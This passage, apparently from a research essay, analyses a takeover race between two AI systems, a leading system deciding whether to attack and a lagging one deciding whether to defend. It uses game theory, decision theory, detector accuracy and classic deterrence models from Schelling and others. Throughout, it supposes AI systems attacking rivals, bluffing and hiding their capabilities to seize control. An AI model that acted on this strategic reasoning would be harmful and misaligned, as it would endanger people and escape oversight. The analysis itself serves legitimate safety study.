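| The laggard sees the attack in secret | 26.3% | Only if attacked | 7.9% | 3.74, 8.84 |
| The leader sees the defence, and the laggard knows it will | Never | Always | 0 | 4, 8 |
| The leader sees the defence in secret | 14.3% | 85.7% | 14.3% | 4.86, 6.86 |

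A laggard with secret access to the leader's plans benefits somewhat because it defends exactly when it needs to. But this access doesn't deter the leader, which attacks as often as before, and 30% of its attacks get past the defence.

Takeover is more likely when the leader can secretly observe the laggard than when neither side can observe the other. The laggard risks having no defence one time in seven, and the leader attacks on exactly those occasions. If the laggard knew it was being observed, it would always defend itself.

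A laggard that can see attacks coming therefore gains by letting the leader know, since its utility rises from 8.84 to 10, whereas a leader that can see defences gains by keeping that secret. But a laggard that can't see attacks would also like the leader to believe it can, and would lose nothing by making the same announcement. The leader therefore has little reason to believe either kind of laggard without some proof, such as a correct description of a plan the leader has not disclosed.

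Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume common knowledge, but deterrence in this example requires less. The leader only has to know that the laggard will see an attack and would rather defend than not. Once the laggard has seen an attack, its best response doesn't depend on what it thinks the leader knows. Common knowledge matters more if the laggard has to infer something from the leader's behaviour, or if either side might be bluffing.

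### Plans that can still change

The passage in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein is about whether the leader has *planned* an attack, and the solution above treats the plan as final. If the leader can change the plan after the laggard has seen it, the laggard can no longer assign probability 0 or 1 to an attack.

If the leader can change its plan without penalty and does not see how the laggard responds, the laggard cannot rely on the plan. A leader that wanted to attack would display a plan not to, wait for the laggard to leave itself undefended, and then attack. The laggard would foresee this and ignore the plan, so the two would be back in the simultaneous game, with a 10.5% probability of takeover.

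If the leader sees the laggard's response before it makes its final choice, the game becomes the one with an observed defence. The laggard defends whether or not an attack is planned, the leader gives up any attack it had planned, and the utilities are 4 and 8. To get 10, the laggard has to see something that the leader cannot later undo, or at least would not want to.

The laggard might only need to see whether the leader has prepared an attack, because an attack takes time to plan and carry out, and a leader that has prepared nothing cannot change its mind and strike at once. Suppose the laggard has finished its takeoff, is still watching, and starts its defence as soon as the leader starts to prepare. Both begin at the same moment, so the lag no longer helps the leader, and the attack wins only if AT is less than DT. In the paper's illustration, the probabilities of the cases where this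 is true add up to 0.22, compared with 0.92 for an attack that starts at the earliest opportunity. With the example's payoffs, the leader would launch the early attack but not the late one.

A laggard that survives long enough to start watching for attack preparations may therefore be fairly safe from later changes of plan, even if it began far behind. This assumes that it notices the preparations immediately and never mistakes anything else for them.

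### A rival that reasons alike

The laggard's choice can also depend on the leader's even if neither sees the other's choice, because two AI systems with similar designs or training might reason similarly. If the leader is deciding to attack, it may take this as evidence that the laggard has anticipated the attack and defended.

A conditional probability does not show why two events are dependent. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a coin with an unknown bias lands heads, heads becomes more probable on the next toss, but the first toss does not influence the second. An attack that the laggard sees causes its defence, but an attack that it cannot see may only be evidence of that defence.

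Philosophers disagree about whether signs should count in a decision. Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given the act. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who set out the distinction in 1978, proposed a causal formula that Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, presents as now standard. We can write the two side by side, with the sum running over the possible states:

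- **Evidential:** the sum of P(state | act) × value of the outcome
- **Causal:** the sum of P(if I were to do the act, the state would obtain) × value of the outcome

If the laggard will see the attack, the conditional "if I were to attack, the laggard would defend" is certainly true, so both formulas give 3 for attacking and both kinds of leader refrain. If the laggard sees nothing, the probability of that conditional is the probability that the laggard defends, which is the unconditional probability in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simultaneous model. An evidential leader could use this probability only if it thought its own choice was no evidence about the laggard's.

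An evidential leader and a causal leader can choose differently. Suppose that neither system can see the other, but their reasoning is so similar that the laggard defends in 95% of the cases where the leader attacks and in only 5% of the cases where it does not. An evidential leader calculates that attacking is worth 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 10 = 3.35, so it refrains. A causal leader that thinks itself equally likely to attack or not puts the probability of a defence at 0.5. It calculates that attacking is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.5, so it attacks.

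Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that this dispute arises wherever similar people face each other in a prisoner's dilemma. In his version, two separated prisoners can each take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if the other declines the thousand. Newcomb's problem offers one person the same thousand, and a million if a reliable process has predicted that the person will decline the thousand. One way to make such a prediction is to put a replica of the person in the same situation and see what it does. Lewis observed that the most readily available replica is the other prisoner. The argument holds whether the prisoners choose at the same time or one after the other, as long as neither choice affects the other.

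Even a poor replica can be enough to make an evidential reasoner decline the thousand. The reasoner declines if the probability it assigns to the two choices matching, averaged over its own two possible choices, is above (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, this threshold is 50.05%. The leader in the running example needs much stronger evidence to refrain from attacking, because attacking an undefended laggard is worth so much to it. It refrains only if the probability of a defence, given an attack, is above 6/7, or about 86%.

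Another difference from Lewis's case is that each of his prisoners gets a thousand dollars more by taking the money, whatever the other does, whereas when q is below 0.4 the leader does better by attacking only if the laggard is undefended. Even a causal leader will therefore hold back if it is confident enough that the laggard has a defence. If q is above 0.4, attacking is better whatever the laggard does, and both theories recommend it. The similarity between the two sides' reasoning can restrain the leader only if q is low enough that being observed by the laggard would restrain it too.

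Lewis took the causal side. He held that it is rational to take the thousand however alike the prisoners are, because each will get the million or not regardless of what he does. By the same argument, the laggard either has a defence or does not, and the leader's holding back would be evidence that it has none but would not remove one.

The main argument on the evidential side is that people who follow its advice tend to do better. Most people who decline the thousand get the million, and most who take it do not. Leslie (1991) goes further. He imagines a perfect double in another half of the universe who throws a stone whenever he does. He describes himself as "quasi-causing" the double's throw, and holds that this is as good as real causation for ensuring that something gets done.

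Causal theorists reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can also accept that it would be rational to prepare for the problem by becoming the sort of person who declines the thousand, since the prediction would then respond to this disposition. They still hold that declining is irrational when the time comes to choose. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks that neither theory gets every case right, because Newcomb cases favour the causal theory and examples devised by Arif Ahmed favour the evidential one.

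The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that an evidential reasoner who reflects on its evidence will take the thousand as well. Its beliefs and desires cause both its choice and the prediction, so once it knows what they are, its choice provides no further evidence about the prediction. A leader that could inspect its own reasoning thoroughly would already know what a laggard with the same reasoning was likely to do, and would learn nothing more by deciding to attack. Its conditional and unconditional probabilities would then be equal, and the two theories would lead to the same choice.

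The causal leader has its own problem, because the probability it assigns to a defence depends on whether it expects to attack. If it is nearly sure that it will attack, it expects a defence, and attacking is worth only about 3.35. If it is nearly sure that it will not, it expects no defence, and attacking is worth about 9.65. Each expectation therefore gives it a reason to do the opposite. *Death in Damascus* quotes a similar predicament from Gibbard and Harper. Death has an appointment with a man the next day, in a city chosen weeks earlier on the basis of reliable predictions. Whether the man stays in Damascus or flees to Aleppo, his choice is strong evidence that Death will be in that city. The leader's beliefs are stable only if it thinks it is about 90% likely to attack. The probability of a defence is then 6/7, and attacking and not attacking are equally good.

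The two systems' different roles create a further problem. Lewis's prisoners face the same choice, so if they are alike they will probably do the same thing. But the leader chooses whether to attack and the laggard whether to defend, so we cannot infer from their similarity alone which choices will occur together. If the laggard can reproduce the leader's reasoning, attacks will coincide with defences. An evidential laggard then treats its own decision not to defend as evidence that no attack is coming, and two evidential systems end up with no attack and no defence, just as they do when the laggard can see the attack. A causal theorist would point out that the leader has passed up an attack that was certain to succeed.

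If the leader is the one that can reproduce the other's reasoning, attacks are correlated with the absence of a defence. An evidential leader that believes this correlation is 95% reliable expects 9.65 from attacking, so it attacks. An evidential laggard with the same belief expects 7.88 from defending and 0.5 from not defending, so it defends. The leader therefore attacks a defended laggard, an outcome both had thought very unlikely.

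## Warning that is unreliable or late

A laggard that can see attacks coming may still miss one, react to one that does not exist, or notice a real one too late. Perfect sight gave the laggard in the running example its best result, with no attack and no defence. Imperfect sight can leave it worse off than if it saw nothing. (The solutions for the running example are again arithmetic on its invented numbers.)

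### How an alarm changes the odds

Suppose first that the leader attacks with a probability of 10%, whatever the laggard does. The laggard's detector raises an alarm in 80% of cases where the leader has planned an attack and in 10% of cases where it hasn't.

In 1,000 such cases there are 100 attacks, which set off 80 alarms, and 900 cases without an attack, which set off 90. Only 80 of the 170 alarms are therefore real. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

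P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / P(alarm) = 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.17 ≈ 0.47

If the detector gives no alarm, the probability of an attack falls to 20/830, or about 2.4%. The laggard should defend when the probability is above 5/19, or 26.3%, so it defends only after an alarm. If the false-alarm rate were above about 25%, the probability would be below 5/19 even after an alarm, and the laggard would do best to ignore the detector.

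Without a detector, the laggard would not defend at all, and its expected utility would be 0.9 × 10 = 9.00. With one, it defends against 80 attacks in every 1,000 cases and gets 5.6 instead of 0 each time. It also defends 90 times when there is no attack, losing 2 each time. The net gain is (448 − 180)/1,000 = 0.268 per case, which raises its expected utility to about 9.27.

### Why free information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker

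A detector could not make this laggard worse off, though it might not help. I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the proof in an unpublished note, as had Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

The proof compares choosing after the signal with choosing before it:

Σ P(signal) × [best expected utility given that signal] ≥ best of [Σ P(signal) × expected utility of one act given that signal]

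On the left side, the decision-maker picks the best act for each signal, while on the right it picks one act for all signals. The left side cannot be smaller, because the decision-maker could still take that one act after every signal. The left side is larger if some signal would change the best act.

In the early 1950s David Blackwell showed how to rank sources of information. One detector is at least as good as another for every decision-maker if we could reproduce the other's signals by adding random errors to its own. For example, we can make a detector that catches 90% of attacks perform like one that catches 80%, with the same false-alarm rate, by randomly suppressing some of its alarms and adding a few others.

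Good's proof assumes that the information is free and that getting it does not change the probability of the event in question. The second assumption holds for a barometer, which doesn't affect the weather, but it may fail for a detector, because a rival might respond to the detector. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* identifies this as a main difference between competitive and non-competitive situations.

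### A leader that knows how good the detector is

Now suppose the leader chooses freely whether to attack and knows the detector's error rates, but cannot tell whether an alarm has sounded. It is still indifferent between the two when 6/7 of its attacks would meet a defence, because the detector does not affect its payoffs.

If the detector catches only 80% of attacks, the laggard cannot defend against 6/7 of them by responding to alarms alone. It must also defend with probability *s* when there is no alarm, where 0.8 + 0.2*s* = 6/7, so *s* = 2/7.

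The laggard will choose at random after silence only if the probability of an attack is then exactly 5/19, which is odds of 5 to 14. But silence is evidence that no attack is coming. It multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.9, so the leader has to attack often for that much danger to remain:

odds of an attack = (5/14) × (0.9/0.2) ≈ 1.61, which is a probability of 0.616.

The laggard defends after every alarm and is indifferent after silence, so its expected payoff is the same as if it always defended. That payoff is 8 − 2.4 × 0.616 = 6.52, compared with 7.37 when it has no detector. Since an attack still succeeds 40% of the time, the probability of takeover rises from 10.5% to 24.7%.

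With a detection rate of 90%, defending after every alarm would meet more than 6/7 of attacks. The leader would then never attack, every alarm would be false, and the laggard would stop responding. In equilibrium, the laggard therefore responds to 20 alarms in 21, since 0.9 × 20/21 = 6/7, and never defends after silence. Now it is an alarm that has to leave the probability of an attack at 5/19. An alarm multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, so the leader must attack rarely:

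odds of an attack = (5/14) × (0.1/0.9) ≈ 0.040, which is a probability of 0.038.

The laggard does as well as if it never defended, which gives it 10 × (1 − 0.038) = 9.62.

| Detection rate, with 10% false alarms | Leader attacks | Laggard defends after an alarm | Laggard defends after silence | Takeover | Laggard's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 26.3% | – | 85.7% | 10.5% | 7.37 |
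| 50% | 39.1% | 100% | 71.4% | 15.7% | 7.06 |
| 80% | 61.6% | 100% | 28.6% | 24.7% | 6.52 |
| 85% | 68.2% | 100% | 4.8% | 27.3% | 6.36 |
| 90% | 3.8% | 95.2% | 0% | 1.5% | 9.62 |
| 99% | 3.5% | 86.6% | 0% | 1.4% | 9.65 |

The equilibrium probability of attack drops abruptly when the detection rate passes 6/7, or about 86%. Below that rate, the laggard must be unsure whether to defend when no alarm sounds. A better detector makes silence stronger evidence that there is no attack, so the leader can attack more often before the laggard would choose to defend without an alarm. Above that rate, the laggard must be unsure whether to defend after an alarm, which is possible only if attacks are rare. At exactly 6/7, the laggard can defend whenever the alarm sounds and not otherwise. The leader is then indifferent between attacking and not attacking, and any probability of attack from 4% to 69% is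 an equilibrium.

Reducing false alarms does not always help the laggard either. At 80% detection, eliminating them would make the absence of an alarm even more reassuring, and the laggard's utility would fall slightly, to 6.46. At 90% detection, cutting them from 10% to 1% would raise its utility to 9.96.

The critical detection rate depends only on the leader's payoffs and on q:

critical rate = (u(victory) − u(no attack)) / ((1 − q) × (u(victory) − u(failed attack)))

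A penalty that lowered a failed attack's value to the leader from 0 to −5 would reduce the required detection rate from 86% to 57%. The 80% detector would then be good enough, and the probability of takeover would be about 2.6%. Without a detector, the same penalty raised that probability to 15.8%. Anyone considering harsher penalties for failed attacks should therefore ask how well the likely victims can detect attacks in advance.

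A similar threshold exists in computer security. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* models a firm that buys software to detect hackers. The software benefits the firm only if its detection rate is above a critical level, and otherwise can leave the firm worse off than having no software.

The detector gives the laggard useful information, but the laggard loses overall because of how the leader reacts to it. If the laggard installed the 80% detector in secret, the leader would go on attacking 26.3% of the time, and the laggard would get 8.40. A laggard with a mediocre detector should therefore keep it secret, whereas a laggard with perfect sight gained by revealing it. The laggard with the mediocre detector would also gain by visibly switching it off, which would bring the laggard back to 7.37. Promising to ignore the detector would not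 work, because the laggard would do better to act on it while it was running.

### Other games in which information hurts

In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that public information, even when it is free, can leave people worse off by destroying opportunities to share risk. Two farmers, one whose crop fails in wet years and one whose crop fails in dry years, would gladly agree before the season to insure each other. If an accurate forecast comes out before they sign, the farmer who is going to have a good harvest has no reason to agree, and both lose their insurance.

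Hirshleifer's farmers lose a bargain, while the laggard's opponent attacks it more often. In both cases, the harm comes from what someone else does once the information exists.

*On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) studies an outsider, called a "maven", who does not play but knows something relevant to the players. It works out which outcomes the maven could make the game's only Nash equilibrium by passing on information, and uses this to derive the information's value. In the running example, if an outsider could reliably report any planned attack, and the leader knew it was doing so, the laggard's utility would rise from 7.37 to 10. If the outsider's reports were only as reliable as the 80% detector, the laggard would pay it to stay silent.

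### Intelligence about a rival's weapons

*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) contains the closest published model to the noisy detector. One country secretly decides whether to build a nuclear bomb, and its enemy decides whether to attack the facilities. The enemy's intelligence system is right with a probability both countries know. A country without a bomb can prove it by opening its facilities, but some regimes would rather be attacked than do so.

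In the paper's worked example, the intelligence is right 80% of the time and 90% of regimes would never open their facilities. Such a regime builds the bomb 82% of the time. The enemy attacks whenever its intelligence reports a bomb, and 37.5% of the time when it correctly reports none. It sometimes attacks after a report of no bomb because regimes build so often that it cannot trust the report, and because the risk of an attack makes building less attractive. Jelnov and colleagues suggest that the 2003 invasion of Iraq may have been such a case.

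This model also has a critical accuracy, at which the regime would be indifferent between building and not building if the enemy always acted on its intelligence. For the worked example, the paper's formula gives about 86%, although the paper prints 81.8%. (The match with the running example's threshold is a coincidence.) As accuracy rises towards the critical value, the regime builds *more* often. Above it, the regime builds less often as accuracy rises further, and the enemy never attacks after a clean report. The enemy does not always attack even when the system reports a bomb, because a false report is now a likely explanation.

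Yet in this model better intelligence never lowers either country's expected payoff, whereas the 80% detector lowers the laggard's. This seems to be because the enemy does better if the threat it acts on is real, while the laggard does worse. The enemy's utility is 0.7 if it destroys a real bomb and 0.2 if it attacks by mistake. The laggard gets 8 if it defends needlessly but only 5.6 if it defends against a real attack, which may still get through. If a defence always worked, the laggard would get 8 either way, and a poor detector would leave it as well off as no detector.

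### Warning that comes too late

So far, a defence begun after an alarm has worked as well as one begun earlier. Suppose instead that the laggard always notices an attack, but late. A defence prepared in advance still loses the race with probability 0.3, while one begun after the laggard notices the attack loses with probability 0.6.

The laggard can defend early or wait. If the leader attacks with probability *a*, defending early is worth 8 − 2.4*a*. Waiting is worth 10 if no attack comes and 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 if one does, or 10 − 6.8*a* on average. The two are equal when 4.4*a* = 2, so *a* = 5/11, or about 45%.

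The leader gets 3 from attacking a laggard that has defended early and 6 from attacking one that has waited. Restraint is worth 4, so the leader is indifferent between attacking and restraint if the laggard defends early two times in three. An attack then succeeds 40% of the time. The leader attacks with probability 5/11, so the probability of takeover is 5/11 × 0.4 = 2/11, or about 18%. The laggard gets 6.91, again less than the 7.37 it would get if it saw nothing.

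| Chance that a defence begun on warning is too late | Leader attacks | Takeover | Laggard's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | Never | 0 | 10 |
| 41% | 69.4% | 27.8% | 6.33 |
| 60% | 45.5% | 18.2% | 6.91 |
| 80% | 33.3% | 13.3% | 7.20 |
| 100% | 26.3% | 10.5% | 7.37 |

The worst warning is one that only just fails to deter an attack. The laggard still has a fair chance of surviving if it waits, so it is tempted to save the resources a defence would use. Defending early is then worthwhile only if the leader attacks often. The laggard has no such reason to wait if the warning always comes too late.

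Whether a warning comes too late depends on how long the attack takes (AT) and how long the defence takes (DT). If a laggard that has finished its takeoff notices the leader's preparations after a delay *w*, the attack wins if AT < DT + *w*. The delay replaces the lag time in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's race. With their illustrative figures of 100 for the attack and 50 for the defence, the laggard has 50 units of time to notice. A faster attack shortens that time by the same amount, so a detector that was once quick enough can become too slow.

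### Whether slight noise destroys a commitment

The tables suggest that a good enough warning works almost as well as a perfect one. Bagwell (1995) seems to contradict this in *Commitment and observability in games*, where he concluded that even slight noise in observing the first mover's action eliminates the advantage of moving first.

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tests this claim with a game that also illustrates the argument. Each player chooses S or C, and the payoffs are in German marks.

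| Payoffs (first mover, second mover) | Second mover plays S | Second mover plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **First mover plays S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **First mover plays C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If neither sees the other's choice, the first mover does better with C whatever the second mover does. The second mover's best reply to C is also C, so both play C and the first mover gets 3.20. If the second mover sees the first mover's choice, it answers S with S and C with C, so the first mover commits to S and gets 4.80.

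Suppose the second mover receives a signal that is wrong 1% of the time. If it is sure that the first mover plays S, it will dismiss any signal of C as an error and play S. But then the first mover could switch to C and get 6.40. The first mover therefore cannot be certain to play S in any equilibrium. In the only equilibrium without randomising, both play C, as if the second mover saw nothing.

In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) reply that this result depends on excluding mixed strategies. Huck and Müller's game also has an equilibrium in which the first mover plays S 99% of the time. A signal of C is then equally likely to be true or false, and the second mover answers it with S about half the time, which is enough to keep the first mover from switching. The outcome is close to the one with perfect observation. Van Damme and Hurkens also give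 a theory of equilibrium selection under which this equilibrium is selected. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) extended the question to more players and found that, outside special cases, at least one outcome of the noiseless game remains approximately an outcome when the noise is small.

Huck and Müller ran the game with students in Berlin, who changed partners every round. With 1% noise, 13 of 20 first movers chose S in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 10% noise, 7 of 20 chose S in the first round and 14 in the fifth. In a separate ten-round session, also with 10% noise, 3 of 11 chose S in the first round and 9 in the last. Second movers mostly acted as if the signal was correct, answering a signal of S with C in only 16 of 212 cases, and the first movers learned to rely on this. The result is evidence against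 Bagwell's prediction for experienced players. It is weaker evidence for the exact mixed equilibrium, because few second movers saw a signal of C.

When neither side sees the other's move, the running example has no equilibrium without randomising, so Bagwell's argument does not lead to a bad equilibrium here. Suppose the laggard moves first and, 10% of the time, the leader misreads whether the laggard has defended. The laggard then defends 98% of the time, and the leader attacks about 23% of the time when the laggard looks undefended. The laggard gets 7.95, compared with 8 if the leader never misread.

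If observing the first mover's action lowers the second mover's payoff even slightly, the damage can be the same as from noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, the equilibrium payoffs are then the same as if the second mover could not observe the action. A second mover that is sure what it would see will not give up any payoff to look. However, *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) shows that a mixed equilibrium preserves the commitment's full value in contests where the second mover can choose how precise a signal to buy. The damage is also small in the running example. If checking whether an attack was planned lowered the laggard's payoff by 0.1, the leader would attack 1.8% of the time and the laggard would still get 9.82.

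### How much depends on equilibrium play

The exact percentages depend heavily on it. With the 80% detector, for example, the leader gets 4 whether it attacks or not, so it has no strong reason to attack exactly 61.6% of the time.

The threshold of 6/7 is more robust, because it also holds when the laggard doesn't look for an equilibrium and just defends whenever the alarm sounds. With the 80% detector, attacking this laggard is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 to the leader, so a leader that knows the rule always attacks, and the laggard gets 4.48. With the 90% detector, attacking is worth 3.7, so the leader never attacks, and the laggard gets 9.80.

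The simple rule therefore does better than equilibrium play above the threshold and much worse below it. If the detector is good enough, a laggard that acts on every alarm deters the leader more effectively than one that reasons its way into ignoring some. *The Fragility of Commitment* similarly reports that commitments that are costly to observe regain their value if the players are only boundedly rational.

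The one-sided approach that Banks and colleagues favour avoids solving for an equilibrium, but it can mislead the laggard here. Suppose a laggard puts the probability of an attack at 10%, buys the 80% detector and keeps the same estimate. It will expect a payoff of 9.27, but it will get 4.48 if the leader has worked out that the laggard will defend exactly when the alarm sounds. An analyst using this approach can and should estimate how the leader would behave once it knew about the detector, but an estimate based on attacks from before the detector existed would leave that reaction out.

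The results also assume that the leader knows how good the detector is. A laggard with the 80% detector would benefit if the leader believed the rate was 90%. The leader would then attack only 3.8% of the time, and the laggard would get 9.62 by never defending. *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019) drops this assumption in a model of a country suspected of building a bomb and its enemy. Only the enemy knows how accurate its intelligence is, and the suspected country has a technology that sometimes disrupts the signal.

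## Two sides that could each strike first

In the games so far, only the leader could attack. If the laggard can attack too, either system may strike simply because it fears that the other is about to.

### Fear of being feared

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear of a surprise attack could reinforce itself until two sides that both wanted peace went to war. The paper became chapter 9 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, where Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the householder wants to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar wants to shoot, and so on. Each further belief seems to add a reason to fire first.

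Schelling begins by giving each belief its own probability. P₁ is the probability that the other side would attack even if it feared nothing, P₂ is the probability that it thinks I would, P₃ is the probability that it thinks I think it would, and so on. The overall probability of an attack would then be

1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…

If every term were 10%, three terms would give 27% and ten would give 65%. Schelling rejects this formula because nothing determines the later terms. Each is a new guess, and the total depends on how many guesses someone makes. He wanted a model in which a few known numbers would determine all the higher-order beliefs.

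### A symmetric example

Suppose that two systems are equally advanced and each can strike or hold back. (The payoffs are invented, and the solutions to the numerical examples in this section are arithmetic on invented numbers unless a source is named.)

| Payoffs (A, B) | B strikes | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A strikes** | 4, 4 | 8, 0 |
| **A holds back** | 0, 8 | 10, 10 |

Both sides prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome, including a successful surprise attack. The worst outcome for either side is to hold back while the other strikes. If A thinks B will strike with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 4*p* + 8(1 − *p*) from striking and 10(1 − *p*) from holding back, so striking is better if *p* is above 1/3.

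If neither side sees the other's choice, mutual restraint and mutual attack are both equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each side strikes with probability 1/3, but this is fragile, because striking becomes the better choice for either side if it thinks the other is even slightly more likely to strike than that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. We can't predict peace or war from the payoffs alone, because each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

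Now suppose A chooses first and B sees the choice. If A holds back, B gets 10 by holding back and 8 by striking, so it holds back too. If A strikes, B strikes back if it can. A therefore gets 10 by holding back and at most 8 by striking. Because B sees A's choice before acting, both sides hold back and the war equilibrium disappears.

Whether it helps for B to see A's choice before moving depends on the payoff from striking a rival that holds back. If that payoff is 12 instead of 8, each side does better by striking, whatever the other does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides strike and get 4. Seeing A's choice doesn't change the outcome, because B would attack even if A held back, and A expects this and strikes.

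The threshold for striking falls steadily before peace becomes impossible:

| Value of striking a rival that holds back | Strike if the chance of being struck is above |
|---|---|
| 6 | 50% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9 | 20% |
| 9.9 | 2.4% |
| Above 10 | Always strike |

At 9.9, both sides still prefer peace, but a suspicion of 3% is enough to start a war if neither can see what the other is doing.

### When suspicion does not spiral

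To find out whether suspicion compounds, Schelling gives each side a known probability of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality, a mistaken view of its payoffs or an accident. Each side then weighs the cost of attacking a rival that would have held back against the cost of holding back when the rival attacks. In the symmetric example, with the original 8, these costs are 2 and 4. A side holds back as long as its rival's probability of a mistaken attack, *P*, satisfies

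*P* / (1 − *P*) < 2/4,

which again means a probability below 1/3.

If each side has a 20% chance of attacking by mistake, both choose restraint, and the chance that at least one attacks is 36%, all of it from mistakes. But if one side's risk rises to 34%, the other attacks to pre-empt it, and the riskier side, expecting this, attacks too. War is then certain, even if the other side had no chance of attacking by mistake.

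Schelling concludes that the effect is all or nothing. If either side's basic risk is enough to make the other strike, the higher-order fears are superfluous. If neither is, both sides can see that they have nothing more to fear. He finds the same pattern when the sides take turns, although in a long game a small risk at every turn can add up to enough that whoever moves first attacks at once.

A gradual spiral can happen only if players become more likely to attack as they become more afraid. Nervous people with guns may behave like this. A committee may too, if its members have different thresholds for war and chance decides who turns up to vote. Schelling's third case is a warning system. A side that feels more threatened may set its system to miss fewer attacks, which also produces more false alarms. In the running example, a false alarm only made the laggard waste a defence, but here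 it sets off an attack, so the rival has more to fear and adjusts its own system in the same way.

Both sides would gain from less sensitive systems, but neither can easily check what evidence the other requires before attacking. Schelling therefore suggests measures that both can see, such as giving up some capacity for surprise or paying to improve the rival's warning system. He compares the two sides to distrustful partners with separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

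In the version of the example with a gain of 12, suppose each side can detect half of all attacks early enough to strike back, and both get 4 when that happens. Attacking a rival that is holding back is then worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, less than the 10 from mutual restraint, so peace is possible again. Any detection rate above 25% is enough. Letting B see A's choice was not enough, because A could not respond to an attack by B. Peace therefore depends on whether each side can respond to a strike by the other.

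### How a rare aggressor can make arming certain

In Schelling's model, the two sides know each other's payoffs and risks. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) drop this assumption and find that the spiral returns, even for players who calculate perfectly.

In their game, two countries decide simultaneously whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building, *c*, but not the other's. If neither builds, both get 0. If both build, each pays its cost. If only one builds, it gets a small advantage μ minus its cost, and the other loses *d*, which is more than any country's cost of building. A country whose cost is below μ builds regardless of what the other does, and is the committed aggressor in this model.

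A country that thinks its rival will build with probability *p* builds if

*c* ≤ (1 − *p*)μ + *pd*.

Suppose *d* is 10, μ is 0.1 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. Only 1.25% of countries are committed aggressors. But if these build, countries with costs of up to about 0.22 will build too, for fear of meeting one. Now 2.8% build, so countries with costs of up to 0.38, or 4.7% of the total, will also build. After fourteen such steps, every country builds, although all of them would have preferred that neither side built.

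Baliga and Sjöström prove that building is the only equilibrium, however small μ is, if a "multiplier condition" holds. The condition is that F(*c*) × *d* is at least *c* for every possible cost *c*, where F(*c*) is the share of countries with a cost of *c* or less. This means that enough countries have costs at or below any given level to frighten a country at that level into building. If the 98.75% that are not aggressors had costs between 6 and 8, the chain would stop with the aggressors, because a 1.25% risk of losing 10 does not justify a cost of 6.

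Schelling's chain stopped because his players have a single known threshold, and a risk below it leads neither of them to strike. When players can be of many types, the chain continues because each slight increase in risk is enough to make some type strike.

The spiral also occurs only if neither country knows the other's cost. In the numerical example, if one country's cost became public, in 97% of cases it would be high enough for there to be an equilibrium in which that country does not build. In that equilibrium, its rival would not build either, unless the rival was a committed aggressor.

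### How talk can help

The countries in this game could talk before choosing whether to build, but each wants the other not to build, whatever its own plans. An aggressor would therefore promise peace as readily as any other country. If the tougher countries were supposed to announce themselves as hawks and the rest as doves, no hawk would want to admit to being one.

Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which talk is informative because it is the countries in the middle that call themselves hawks. With the same numbers as before, it works as follows:

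| Type of country | Cost of building | Share | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 1.2 | 15% | Dove |
| Fairly tough | 1.2 to 1.7 | 7% | Hawk |
| Normal | Above 1.7 | 78% | Dove |

If both say "hawk", neither builds, since each has revealed that it isn't one of the toughest. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. If both say "dove", a very tough side builds and a normal one does not.

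A fairly tough country says "hawk" because it wants above all to do the same as its rival, and saying "hawk" lets it know exactly what the rival will do. A very tough country says "dove" because this makes its rival least likely to build. Baliga and Sjöström give Hitler as an example, for signing a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to respect. A normal country also says "dove". It accepts the risk of trusting an aggressor because it finds building expensive and aggressors are fairly rare.

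In the numerical example, the probability that neither side builds rises from zero to about 62% when the two sides can talk. It would be about 85% if μ were 0.01 instead of 0.1, and Baliga and Sjöström prove that it approaches 1 as μ shrinks.

They warn that this result does not apply to a decision to start a war if striking first brings a large advantage. Each side would then want to attack even if it trusted the other, as in the symmetric example with a gain of 12. Talk also cannot solve the problem if the danger comes from faulty warning systems.

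### Arming in secret

The countries in that model start out with secrets. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) shows that countries can also create secrets through their own choices. Its two states have no private information at first. Each invests in military strength, and then they bargain. If bargaining fails, they fight, and the outcome depends on how much each has invested. In a large class of such games, each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

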